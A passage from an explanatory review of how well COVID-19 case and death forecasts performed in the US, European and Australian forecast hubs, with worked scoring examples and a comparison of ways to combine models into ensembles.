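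How overconfident the forecasts were depended heavily on the horizon. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who led the hub, reported that the ensemble's 95% intervals contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes one week ahead for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Three and four weeks ahead, coverage for cases fell below 80%, while for deaths it was still 88% at four weeks. The ensemble beat the baseline on average at every horizon, but its advantage for cases shrank as the horizon grew.

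### Forecasts for small places

Lopez and colleagues expected small counties to be easier to forecast because many of them report few cases or none, so they divided the counties into five equal groups by population and scored each group separately. Relative to the baseline, most models did worse as places got smaller. The Los Alamos model, for example, was more accurate than the baseline for states but less accurate for smaller counties. Three models did better relative to the baseline as places got smaller, and the hub ensemble's relative WIS was nearly the same at every scale.

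A likely reason is that small counts vary more by chance, relative to their size. If a county reports 6 cases one week and 12 the next, the doubling may come from a single household or batch of tests, and a model that treats it as growth will forecast badly. In a state with 6,000 cases, a doubling is almost certainly not due to chance. A persistence forecast does not extend the latest change, so its errors are smaller when that change is noise. This is unfortunate because local forecasts would be the most useful for local decisions.

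### Sorting weeks into phases

To see when forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues assigned each week in each state to one of four epidemic phases, using published estimates of the reproduction number for that week's Wednesday. A week counted as increasing if the number had at least a 90% probability of being above 1, and as decreasing if it had at least a 90% probability of being below 1.

The remaining weeks, when the estimate was too close to 1 to call, were labelled according to the weeks before and after them. Uncertain weeks between two periods clearly above 1 counted as increasing. Those between a rise and a decline were a peak, and those between a decline and a new rise were a nadir.

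Because the WIS grows with the number of cases, raw scores from different phases are not comparable. For each model, Lopez and colleagues fitted a regression of the logarithm of the WIS on the phase, the horizon and the number of reported cases. They used it to estimate the model's score in each phase at an average number of cases. At that average, six teams' models and the hub ensemble had a lower expected WIS than the baseline, and eight models had a higher one.

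The phases depend on what happened afterwards, since a week is known to be a peak only once cases have started to fall. As the forecaster's dilemma implies, some of the difference between phases would therefore appear even with perfect forecasts. This effect cannot explain all of the difference, because coverage was also too low across all weeks combined.

### Accuracy in each phase

Most teams' forecasts were worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. Teams generally forecast too few cases during rises and too many during declines. For nearly all teams, coverage (the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals) was highest when cases were at a low point. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50%.

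Most models scored better at peaks and low points, but Lopez and colleagues divided each model's score in a phase by the baseline's average over all phases, not by the baseline's score in that phase. A ratio below 1 at the peak therefore does not show that a model beat the baseline there, because the baseline also did relatively well at the peak. Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub ensemble had ratios below 1 in all four phases.

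The study also examined whether forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly. It classified a forecast as increasing if the whole 50% interval lay above the last observed count, so the forecast probability of a rise was at least 75%. It classified a forecast as decreasing if the whole interval lay below that count, and as stable or uncertain otherwise.

Stable or uncertain forecasts were the most common overall, and only a minority of forecasts for weeks when cases rose confidently predicted an increase. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common for the peak weeks. Teams also often forecast a decrease for weeks that turned out to be the low point, and some frequently did so for weeks when cases were rising.

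Lopez and colleagues interpret the forecasts for peak weeks as wrongly predicting continued growth. That is partly an effect of the method. In the twelve-week example used earlier, cases reached 340 in week 4 and peaked at 600 in week 6. A forecaster who predicted at the end of week 4 that cases would be higher in week 6 was right, yet the study would count this as a forecast of growth for a peak week. The mistake is to predict, at the peak, that cases will keep growing in the weeks after it.

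Most teams forecast too few cases for peak weeks because their underprediction during the rise carried over, though several teams forecast too many. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that every ensemble they tested tended to overshoot at local peaks, more so for cases than for deaths. Both findings could be true if forecasts made during the rise were too low for the peak, while forecasts made near the peak were too high for later weeks.

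Part of this overshoot can be corrected. Gibson and colleagues retrospectively applied epimodulation, their adjustment for the falling number of susceptible people, to the hub ensemble's forecasts of hospital admissions. This improved accuracy by 10.0% before and during peaks and by 5.2% overall.

### Why a flat forecast was hard to beat

The baseline beat most teams both when cases were rising and when they were falling, even though it predicts no change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wide prediction intervals.

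In this example, a region has just reported 800 cases. A confident team forecasts a median of 900, a 50% interval from 870 to 930 and a 95% interval from 820 to 980. The baseline has a median of 800, a 50% interval from 650 to 950 and a 95% interval from 300 to 1,300. The table gives each forecast's WIS for three possible outcomes.

| Next week's count | Confident team | Flat baseline |
|---|---|---|
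| 800 (growth stops) | 64 | 40 |
| 900 (growth as the team expected) | 8 | 60 |
| 1,200 (a surge) | 264 | 220 |

The team predicted the rise, and its median was 100 cases closer to the outcome than the baseline's, but it scored worse because the outcome was so far outside its intervals. Missing the 95% interval added 88 points to its WIS, while the baseline's 95% interval contained the outcome. The baseline also scores better when growth stops, because its forecast of no change is then exactly right. This is why it did relatively well at peaks, when counts often change little from one week to the next.

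The baseline's intervals are based on all past weekly changes in the same place, so after a large wave they stay wide even when few cases are being reported. Most teams therefore did better than the baseline at low points, with narrower intervals that still contained the count.

A team that scored worse than the baseline while cases were rising may have predicted the rise but been too confident about its speed. In the periods with the worst scores, the hub ensemble and other teams often predicted possible or probable increases, but not at the rate that occurred.

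### From the first winter wave to the Delta wave

The first clear sign that the ensemble's forecasts could be unreliable came in November 2020, as the winter wave began. Across all states and territories, fewer than half of the reported counts fell inside its 95% prediction intervals, even for forecasts one week ahead.

Forecasters missed the end of that wave as well. In January 2021, the CDC's page *COVID-19 Forecasts* gave an ensemble forecast of 1.3 to 2.4 million new cases for the week ending 6 February, about four weeks after the last data shown. It described the trend as stable or uncertain in every state and territory, but cases soon fell substantially. Of the national forecasts from January 2021 that Lopez and colleagues plotted, only the one-week-ahead forecast had a 95% interval that contained the reported count.

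Scores then improved, and all models had a low WIS in June 2021 because there were few cases. Within weeks the Delta variant had started another wave, and the ensemble again did worse than the baseline in several weeks, especially at longer horizons.

A few models predicted parts of the Delta wave. According to Ray and colleagues, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub that predicted rapid growth at the start of the wave, in July 2021, and it had the best relative WIS that month by a wide margin. Reich and colleagues credit this partly to its use of data on which variants were circulating. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to wane, and a few weeks later it had the worst relative WIS of any model.

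### The cut to one week

The hub's leaders shortened the horizon of their official case forecasts from four weeks to two on 6 September 2021, and to one on 27 September. They kept producing forecasts up to four weeks ahead as a separate ensemble for research.

Reich and colleagues say they set no criteria in advance for which forecasts to publish. After looking at the results, they adopted an informal rule that forecasts were reliable enough to publish unless their 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the targets they suspended had broken this rule. Coverage of one-week case forecasts could therefore fall below 50% in November 2020 without breaking the rule, as long as it stayed there for no more than three weeks.

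Since they chose the rule after seeing the data, it describes past failures and is not an independent test. Its focus on repeated failures is sensible, though, because forecasts for different states tend to miss together. One bad week may be a single piece of bad luck, but failures over consecutive weeks and in separate waves are much harder to attribute to chance.

Because very wide intervals would satisfy the rule, Reich and colleagues also checked that the ensemble added something beyond the baseline. They were considering widening the ensemble's intervals based on its past errors, but warned that this could make them too wide to be useful for making decisions.

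They also explained that forecasts three and four weeks ahead could look accurate for months and then fail for a sustained period, so evidence would probably have to cover both the rise and the fall of another wave to change their minds.

### Omicron and the end of published case forecasts

The next wave began less than three months later. The White House's *COVID-19 Press Briefing* (2021) of 22 December reported an average of 149,331 new cases a day, up 25.2% in a week. New hospital admissions had fallen by 1.8% over nearly the same days. Admissions follow infections with a longer delay than case reports do, so forecasters got no warning of the surge from the hospital data.

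The final ensemble forecasts that the CDC published had the highest (worst) WIS of the period at every geographical scale. In most places the reported count fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon, including one week. One-week intervals had missed the reported count in about as many places in November 2020, but by December 2021 forecasters had more than a year of additional data and experience, and the official ensemble had already dropped the longer horizons.

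On 22 December, the day of the briefing, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. It explained on a replacement page, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), that more reported counts than expected had fallen outside the forecast intervals at all four horizons. The CDC would go on collecting case forecasts but would not summarise them until it saw sustained improvement. It also warned readers not to rely on the forecasts, even the ensemble, for decisions about whether or when a trend might change rapidly.

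The COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021) continued to publish a one-week forecast. On 28 December, its ensemble gave a 95% interval of 1.06 to 2.03 million cases for the week ending 1 January 2022. The White House's daily average for 14 to 20 December amounts to about 1.05 million cases a week, so the interval ranged from almost no growth since mid-December to almost a doubling. That range reflected the real uncertainty but gave planners little to act on.

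Individual models had the same trouble as in the Delta wave. Ray and colleagues report that JHUAPL-Bucky, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, was one of the few models to capture the rise at the beginning of the Omicron wave, but that it then overshot near the peak in January 2022.

In tests by Reich and colleagues, adding signals from digital surveillance improved case forecasts only modestly. Most of the gain came when cases were stable, and it often vanished when they were rising fast. Deaths were easier to forecast because reported cases provided an early signal.

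The COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting case forecasts in the week of 20 February 2023, according to its methods timeline. It continued to collect forecasts of hospital admissions until May 2024.

Lopez and colleagues concluded that case forecasts were not reliable enough to guide the pandemic response on their own, though they may help when read alongside other data such as hospital admissions. The one-week-ahead results are consistent with that conclusion. The ensemble did better than persistence on average, but its intervals were least reliable at the start of a surge, when health departments need them most.

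### LNQ-ens1, the model that stopped early

LNQ-ens1, the top-scoring model that left the hub before the Delta wave, also had prediction intervals with close to the right coverage in every phase, including when cases were increasing. The strength of this evidence depends on which weeks the model forecast.

The evaluation period began in late July 2020, and the team made its last forecasts in early June 2021. The model made forecasts for about two-thirds of the whole period, so the team must have missed few weeks before it stopped. Its record therefore includes the winter wave, when the coverage of the ensemble's one-week forecasts fell below half. This makes its good score stronger evidence than one from quiet months alone.

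LNQ-ens1 also stayed accurate over time. Ray and colleagues studied an ensemble that weighted models by their accuracy over the previous 12 weeks, and it forecast cases well for the many months that LNQ-ens1 contributed. Giving LNQ-ens1 extra weight would not have kept helping if its lead had come from a few lucky weeks. When LNQ-ens1 stopped contributing, the ensemble shifted that model's weight to Karlen-pypm, whose case forecasts were much less stable.

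Missing the Delta and Omicron surges does not directly improve LNQ-ens1's relative WIS, because that measure uses pairwise comparisons. Coverage has no such adjustment. The hub ensemble's coverage includes both surges, when coverage fell sharply, but LNQ-ens1's does not. This must explain some of the gap in coverage between the two, and comparing them over the same weeks would show how much.

The comparison by phase has the same weakness, because Lopez and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, using the weeks that the model had forecast. The increasing phase for LNQ-ens1 covers the rises of 2020 and any smaller ones before June 2021, while for the ensemble it also includes Delta and the start of Omicron. Rises driven by a new variant are harder to forecast than the earlier ones, and adjusting for the number of cases does not correct for that.

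Nobody knows how well LNQ-ens1 would have done had its team continued. Karlen-pypm went from best to worst within weeks, so a strong record in one wave is weak evidence about the next. But LNQ-ens1 had already forecast well through both the rise and the fall of the winter wave, which Karlen-pypm failed to do in the Delta wave.

Even if the ensemble's lead was real, other forecasters could not easily reproduce it. The lead may have come from one of its three machine learning models, from the data they used, or from the judgement of the people who set the weights by hand. Combining models cannot fully explain it, because the other ensembles in the evaluation scored worse. Lopez and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart using the brief description in the archive. They suggest testing models with individual features removed, on stable past data, which would require the code and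 a record of the weekly choices.

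## Real-time forecasts of COVID-19 cases in Europe and Australia

Three other projects collected case forecasts before the outcomes were known. The German and Polish hub started in June 2020 and largely merged into a European hub in April 2021. In Australia, a consortium of researchers produced weekly forecasts under contract to the government. Their records help show whether the US results were specific to US data and epidemic waves.

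### Germany and Poland in late 2020

The organisers of the German and Polish hub registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020 and scored two periods separately. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers the first period, from 12 October to 19 December 2020. Thirteen teams took part, as the second wave began in both countries and governments repeatedly changed restrictions and testing rules.

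The table gives the average WIS for weekly cases in both periods for the median ensemble and the hub's three reference models (persistence, growth extrapolation and exponential smoothing).

| | Persistence | Growth extrapolation | Exponential smoothing | Median ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October–December 2020** | | | | |
| Germany, 1 week ahead | 12,998 | 10,522 | 11,014 | 8,094 |
| Germany, 2 weeks ahead | 25,543 | 26,195 | 28,625 | 25,017 |
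| Poland, 1 week ahead | 18,119 | 11,917 | 14,100 | 8,862 |
| Poland, 2 weeks ahead | 35,107 | 34,212 | 37,980 | 24,620 |
| **January–April 2021** | | | | |
| Germany, 1 week ahead | 7,953 | 5,715 | 10,281 | 4,660 |
| Germany, 2 weeks ahead | 17,330 | 14,679 | 22,026 | 12,734 |
| Poland, 1 week ahead | 9,736 | 5,992 | 7,787 | 4,403 |
| Poland, 2 weeks ahead | 22,709 | 22,165 | 21,510 | 16,241 |

The organisers later wrote that most models in the first period struggled to improve meaningfully on persistence for cases. At one and two weeks ahead, this was truer of Germany than of Poland. In Germany, only four individual models beat persistence at one week, and only two at two weeks. In Poland, all but one of the models with a full enough record beat it at both horizons. Beyond two weeks, almost no model was meaningfully better than persistence in either country.

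Persistence did well in Germany because cases levelled off for about half of the period. In early November, most of the other models still projected that October's growth would continue. Their forecasts also differed widely. On 19 October, some models forecast that German cases would return to the lower counts of earlier weeks, while others forecast exponential growth. On almost every forecast date, at least two models gave 95% intervals that overlapped barely or not at all.

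Changes in testing and reporting made the counts harder to predict. Germany's public health institute warned that the figures for 9 to 15 November were only partly comparable with earlier ones. On 24 November, the Polish authorities added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to the record. Only two Polish teams explicitly allowed for this.

Each country had only nine two-week forecasts, so small differences in the average score mean little. The ensemble and persistence were effectively tied at two weeks in Germany, with the ensemble slightly ahead at 25,017 against 25,543.

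### Steadier restrictions in early 2021

The second period had 15 models and twelve weekly forecast dates, from 11 January to 29 March 2021. Restrictions were strict but fairly stable, and cases fell or rose for weeks at a time. Bracher and colleagues report that a modest majority of models now beat persistence. One week ahead, six of 11 models did so in Germany and seven of 10 in Poland. Two weeks ahead, five of 10 did so in Germany and six of nine in Poland.

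Persistence is easy to beat when cases rise or fall for long stretches, so growth extrapolation is the harder test for this period. The only individual models that beat it one week ahead in Germany were a compartmental model and the crowd forecast described earlier, which combined volunteers' judgements. The ensemble's one-week WIS was 18% lower than growth extrapolation's in Germany and 27% lower in Poland.

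Growth extrapolation also did better than persistence in the less settled first period. Its one-week WIS was 19% to 38% lower in all four combinations of country and period, so carrying recent growth forward was useful for forecasting the next week's count even when the wave was about to level off. Two weeks ahead, the two methods were nearly equal in three of the four combinations.

The ensemble improved on persistence less for regions than for whole countries, especially in Germany. Across the 16 German states, its one-week WIS was 0.89 times that of persistence, compared with 0.59 for the country as a whole. Across Poland's 16 provinces, the ratio was 0.60, compared with 0.45 nationally. The regional ensembles combined fewer models, because few teams submitted regional forecasts, and they had to predict smaller, noisier counts.

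### The Alpha rebound and the Polish peak

Most models missed the main turning point of the second period, when cases in both countries began to rise again in late February 2021 as the Alpha variant replaced the earlier strain. They kept forecasting a decline until the case counts rose. Experience in Britain and Denmark had already made a new wave seem likely, but its timing and strength were uncertain because representative sequencing data were scarce.

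Only two of the teams forecasting for Germany added a second variant to their models, and both did so on 1 March, after the rise had begun. One was the team behind Karlen-pypm, which later went from the best model to the worst during the US Delta wave. Its German forecast changed from the lowest of all the models to the highest. Over the whole period, its one-week WIS in Germany was 13,629, far worse than persistence.

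One model, ITWW-county_repro, did predict an upturn in Germany on 15 February. It extrapolates growth county by county and adds up the results, so it may have picked up early rises in a few states. But it had also predicted upturns earlier in the same decline, and its one-week WIS for Germany was 12,418, worse than the 7,953 for persistence. Evaluating the models only at that moment would rank it first, which is an example of the forecaster's dilemma.

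The Polish peak, in the week ending 3 April, is a better example of foresight. Two Polish models that simulate individual people, MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel, predicted the downturn, while the ensemble and most other models predicted a sustained increase. The two teams later explained that they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, which it did on 27 March, and had allowed for possible seasonal effects. Both had drawn on the effects of earlier Polish restrictions.

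MOCOS-agent1 had a two-week WIS of 11,380 in Poland, well below the ensemble's 16,241, though much of that advantage came from this one peak. ICM-agentModel also beat the ensemble at longer horizons, but its one-week WIS of 15,824 was worse than that of the persistence forecast. That score includes the hub's penalty for at least one missed week. Even so, knowledge of national policy seems to have helped these models predict the direction of the epidemic more than the next week's count.

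When Bracher and colleagues pooled the two periods, the ensemble was about as good as the best individual models for cases one and two weeks ahead, but it did not beat persistence three and four weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals four weeks ahead contained only 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. This is consistent with the US hub's decision, a few months later, to stop publishing case forecasts beyond one week.

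### The European hub

The European hub collected forecasts for 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* evaluates the hub's first year, from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022, which included the Delta and first Omicron waves. The evaluation included 29 of the 48 models that contributed.

The ensemble had a better relative WIS than 83% of the other models' 886 scores for cases (from 23 models) and 91% of their 763 scores for deaths (from 20 models). Each score summarises one model's forecasts for one country, horizon and outcome over the weeks it covered. In three countries, the ensemble's case forecasts beat those of every other model.

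The typical individual model did slightly worse than persistence. Across cases and deaths, the median relative WIS was 1.04 for the individual models and 0.71 for the ensemble.

The ensemble's advantage for cases shrank as the horizon lengthened. Its median relative WIS across countries was 0.62 one week ahead and 0.90 four weeks ahead. Its 50% and 95% intervals contained about the right share of outcomes one week ahead, but that share fell further short at longer horizons. The US and German-Polish results followed the same pattern. The European baseline was harder to beat than the German and Polish one because its range widened with the horizon.

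The evaluators excluded forecasts made around counts that a later release changed by more than 5%, so the scores measure accuracy only when the data were reasonably sound. A health ministry reading the forecasts in such a week could not have known that the latest count was wrong.

### The median against the mean

The European hub's ensemble took the mean of the models' quantiles until 26 July 2021. The organisers then switched to the median because a few extreme forecasts had given the mean ensemble enormously wide ranges.

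A single model can pull the mean far from the other models' forecasts, as in the earlier example of a software error. If the error is in an upper quantile, the ensemble's central forecast may still be sensible, but the ensemble's score will include a large penalty for spread every week until the team corrects its model.

The organisers later rebuilt both versions for the whole year. The table gives each version's score divided by the persistence baseline's score.

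| Weeks ahead | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The mean ensemble was slightly better than the median ensemble for cases one week ahead. The median was clearly better for cases three and four weeks ahead and for deaths at every horizon. For deaths one week ahead, the mean's score was almost twice as bad as persistence's, even though most of the models in the ensemble were reasonable. Giving more weight to models with better scores corrected most of the mean's poor performance on deaths, but did not improve the median.

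This comparison includes the 20 weeks in which the organisers had already seen the mean go wrong, so it is not an independent test of the median. The German and Polish hub chose the median in advance, which makes it a fairer but much smaller test. For cases, its median ensemble scored better in Germany, while its mean ensemble usually scored better in Poland. The median helps mainly by protecting against absurd forecasts, so its benefit depends on how many of them a hub receives. A hub open to anyone will probably receive more than a small group whose members check one another's work.

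### Australia's small ensemble

In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluate about 100,000 predictions that their consortium made between July 2020 and December 2022. The consortium forecast daily cases up to 28 days ahead in each of Australia's eight states and territories. Two of its four teams used compartmental models, one used a branching process, and one used an autoregression trained on case data from around the world. The ensemble contained 3.03 models on average.

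Each week the teams reviewed one another's forecasts and agreed on which to include. The most common reason for leaving out a version of a model was that its recent forecasts had been consistently too high or too low. The rest were weighted so that each team counted equally.

Unlike the hubs, the Australian ensemble pooled simulated paths of daily cases, drawn from the 2,000 that each team supplied. If one model forecasts 700 to 900 cases and another 1,100 to 1,300, averaging their quantiles gives a range of 900 to 1,100, to which neither model gives much probability. Pooling their paths gives a range of 700 to 1,300 with a gap in the middle, so disagreement between models widens the forecast.

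Moss and colleagues scored the forecasts on the logarithmic scale with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates. This score can be read as a relative error that accounts for the whole forecast distribution. Averaged over all states and territories, the score was 0.18 for the first week, 0.29 for the second, 0.40 for the third and 0.50 for the fourth.

The models were compared with the ensemble, not with persistence, so the results do not show how much better the forecasts were than assuming no change. On days with at least one case, the ensemble ranked first or second about two-thirds of the time and in the top three 98.7% of the time. Some of this is expected, because a random order of the three models and the ensemble would put the ensemble in the top two half the time. Pooling also guarantees that the ensemble's CRPS is no worse than the average of its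 members' scores, so it can hardly ever come last.

The autoregression was about as good as the ensemble. On the median day with cases, its score was 0.2% better than the ensemble's, while the other three models' scores were 7% to 19% worse. But no model was reliably best in any phase, and recent rankings did not predict future ones.

The forecast intervals were best calibrated up to the end of 2021, when Australia was suppressing local outbreaks and most places had few cases or none. Australia reported only 874 cases from October 2020 to the end of May 2021. The forecasts performed worst in the first Omicron wave, from January to March 2022, when governments were lifting restrictions and the variant was spreading fast. They were first too low and then too high, their intervals were too narrow, and they predicted the peaks about two weeks late. The ensemble contained an average of 3.41 models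 in this wave, more than in any other period, so a shortage of models does not explain the poor performance.

Moss and colleagues attribute it partly to the compartmental models, which did not allow for the drop in vaccine protection against Omicron, rapid changes in the share of infections reported, or reduced contact during the school holidays. Two teams tried to produce an earlier, smaller peak by changing their assumptions about immunity and reporting. But when they refitted the models to the pre-peak counts, the other parameters shifted to compensate and the forecasts changed little, which is the ambiguity described earlier for SIR models.

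Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low, while those made within a week of it were more often too high. This fits the explanation suggested above for the seemingly contradictory US findings about peaks.

The consortium's best forecast of a turning point came in June 2022. Its report of 11 June predicted falling cases everywhere, in line with recent counts. On 16 June, the modellers received genetic data from New South Wales, which let them estimate how much faster the BA.5 variant of Omicron was spreading than its predecessors. They added this growth advantage to the compartmental models, and the next forecasts predicted rising cases in every state and territory before the counts showed a rise. Cases began to increase later that month and peaked in July.

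It is only one episode, but it shows that an upturn caused by a new variant can be predictable if sequencing data arrive early enough and the models can use them. The German forecasters lacked this combination in February 2021. The timing of the peak that follows is harder to predict.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Across the hubs, forecasts of deaths lost less of their value at longer horizons than forecasts of cases did. In the European hub, the ensemble's median relative WIS rose from 0.69 one week ahead to 0.76 four weeks ahead for deaths, and from 0.62 to 0.90 for cases. One week ahead, the ensemble improved on persistence slightly more for cases than for deaths.

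The German and Polish results are similar. The table gives the median ensemble's WIS divided by that of persistence.

| | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 2 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, late 2020 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Poland, late 2020 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Poland, early 2021 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

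At one week, neither outcome has a consistent advantage. At two weeks, the ensemble did better on deaths in all four rows.

The US evaluation of death forecasts by Cramer and colleagues covers a much longer period, 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Of 27 models, 18 beat the baseline, compared with only seven of 22 for state-level case forecasts. The models' advantage over the baseline grew with the horizon. One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline's 35.8, and the best scored 24.9. Four weeks ahead, 19 models beat the baseline's 70.1, and the best scored 39.9.

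Formal tests of US death forecasts gave similar results. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, found that no team outperformed a simple time-series benchmark one week ahead, but some did three and four weeks ahead.

The main reason is that deaths follow cases, so part of the future is already in the data. Suppose 1% of reported cases die, a quarter of them one week after the report, half after two weeks and a quarter after three. If the last three weekly case counts were 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, next week's deaths will be

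1% × (¼ × 8,000 + ½ × 6,000 + ¼ × 4,000) = 60

and the forecaster needs no forecast of cases at all. Deaths in the week after that depend partly on next week's cases. If cases fall to 6,000, there will be 70 deaths, and if they rise to 10,000, there will be 80. A forecaster who cannot tell whether cases will rise or fall by a quarter can still predict deaths to within about 7%.

Forecasters relied heavily on this relationship, and 24 of the 28 models in the US evaluation took case counts as an input. Cases have no comparable early signal. Bracher and colleagues explain that case forecasts mostly have to project the spread of infection forward, which means extrapolating the trend unless the model anticipates changes in restrictions. According to the European evaluation, COVID-19 typically passes from one person to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast for more than two weeks ahead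 holds only if transmission and testing stay stable over several rounds of infection.

The delay between infection and death also varies from person to person, so the deaths from a sharp spike in infections are spread over several weeks. In the example, each week's deaths are calculated from an average of three weeks of cases, so they rise and fall more gently than cases do. Health authorities also recorded deaths more consistently than cases and corrected the death counts less often.

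Death forecasts still failed in some of the same ways as case forecasts. In the US waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes in some of these waves, including in North Dakota and Florida.

The link between cases and deaths can also change. In December 2020, most models in the German and Polish study considerably underestimated the rise in German deaths. Total cases had been level until early that month, but cases had kept rising in the oldest age groups, where the risk of death is highest. Most models did not separate cases by age, so the level total probably led them to forecast that deaths would level off too.

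## Re-analyses of archived forecasts: combining models and comparing model types

Hubs store every team's full forecast, so researchers can build ensembles that nobody published at the time and score them on the same weeks. They can also group the models by type and compare the groups. Archives are better suited to studying ensembles, because researchers can build one from the stored quantiles alone but can learn little from them about how a team produced its forecast.

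### Three ways to combine forecasts

Suppose three models forecast next week's cases in one region, each with a normal distribution.

| | Lower end of 95% interval | Median | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 800 | 900 |
| Model B | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Model C | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

A median ensemble takes the middle value at each quantile level, which gives a lower end of 700 (from Model A), a median of 900 (from Model B) and an upper end of 1,100 (from Model C). A mean ensemble averages the three values at each level, which gives a median of 900 and an interval from 733 to 1,067.

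A pooled forecast, like Australia's, averages the models' probabilities instead of their case counts. The probability of 700 cases or fewer is 2.5% under Model A, 9.6% under Model B and almost zero under Model C, so the pooled probability is their average, 4.0%. The pool's 2.5% quantile is therefore below 700, and the pooled interval runs from 673 to 1,127.

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, explain what each method assumes. Averaging quantiles treats the models as imprecise estimates of one true distribution, so their disagreement is an error that should cancel out. Pooling treats them as alternative predictions, one of which is right, so their disagreement adds to the uncertainty:

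variance of the pool = average variance of the models + variance of the models' means

In the example, this variance is 9,544 + 6,667 = 16,211, so the standard deviation is 127 cases. The mean ensemble has a standard deviation of 85 cases, the average of the three models' standard deviations.

Suppose a software error makes Model C's forecast ten times too high, with a median of 10,000 and an interval from 9,000 to 11,000. The table gives each ensemble's median and 95% interval, and its WIS if 950 cases are reported.

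| | All three models sound | WIS | Model C ten times too high | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of quantiles | 900 (700–1,100) | 23 | 900 (700–1,200) | 25 |
| Mean of quantiles | 900 (733–1,067) | 22 | 3,900 (3,433–4,367) | 2,654 |
| Pooled distribution | 900 (673–1,127) | 24 | 907 (673–10,734) | 182 |

The three ensembles score about the same until the error occurs. The mean then gives a forecast far from any model's own. The pool's centre remains sensible because two-thirds of its probability still comes from Models A and B, but the other third lies around 10,000. The median hardly changes because it depends on the rank of Model C's forecast, not its size.

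In February 2021, Ohio added a large batch of older deaths to its count, and the teams' forecasts of deaths in the state then differed by several orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues found that mean and median ensembles scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly when one team submitted an extreme forecast. The US hub had switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

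Using the median is a disadvantage when the outlying model is right. In July 2021, only Karlen-pypm predicted rapid growth in US cases, and its forecast could barely change a median ensemble. Ray and colleagues considered removing extreme forecasts before combining the rest, but warned that this could also remove the only model predicting a surge. Their median ensembles also tended to forecast lower numbers than the mean ensembles, which worsened the calibration of the case forecasts because they were already too low.

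Shandross and colleagues compared the methods on influenza hospital admissions, using 42 models from the 2021–22 and 2022–23 FluSight seasons. The median of quantiles had the best WIS, with coverage close to the right level. The pools came second, with intervals that were usually too wide, and the mean of quantiles had the worst WIS. But in a few periods of rapid change in 2022–23, the pools' wide intervals contained outcomes that the median's intervals missed, and the pools scored better on one-week-ahead forecasts.

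### How many models an ensemble needs

Simply comparing weeks with many models to weeks with few is misleading, because the number of models changes along with the epidemic. The Australian ensemble had the most models during the first Omicron wave, when it performed worst, so Moss and colleagues could not tell whether having more models helped.

Two studies avoid this problem by building every possible ensemble of a given size from the same set of models. Twelve models, for example, can form 495 ensembles of four. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) did this for US forecasts of influenza-like illness, influenza admissions, and COVID-19 cases, admissions and deaths. Every ensemble of more than three models beat the baseline. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average score by only 2%, but cut the interquartile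 range of the scores (the spread of the middle half) by 56.5%. Fox and colleagues advise hubs to aim for at least four validated models.

In November 2026, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues published *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a similar analysis of the European hub. They used forecasts of cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France on 52 dates from March 2021 to March 2022. Scores usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, then levelled off or improved slowly. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat persistence.

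The scores also became less variable as the ensembles grew. This is partly because larger ensembles overlap more, since any two ensembles of eight drawn from 12 models share at least four members. But the spread also narrowed among small ensembles, some of which had no members in common. Hub organizers cannot know in advance which models will be good, and a larger ensemble therefore makes that knowledge less important.

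The gains shrink quickly because models tend to make the same mistakes. If N models are unbiased and equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

times the error of one model. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, calculated an average correlation of about 0.60 for a subset of the US hub's case models. At that value, two models have 0.89 times the error of one, four have 0.84, seven have 0.81 and 28 have 0.78. Even infinitely many would only reach 0.77. Going from four to seven reduces the error by about 3%, close to the 2% that Fox and colleagues observed for influenza admissions.

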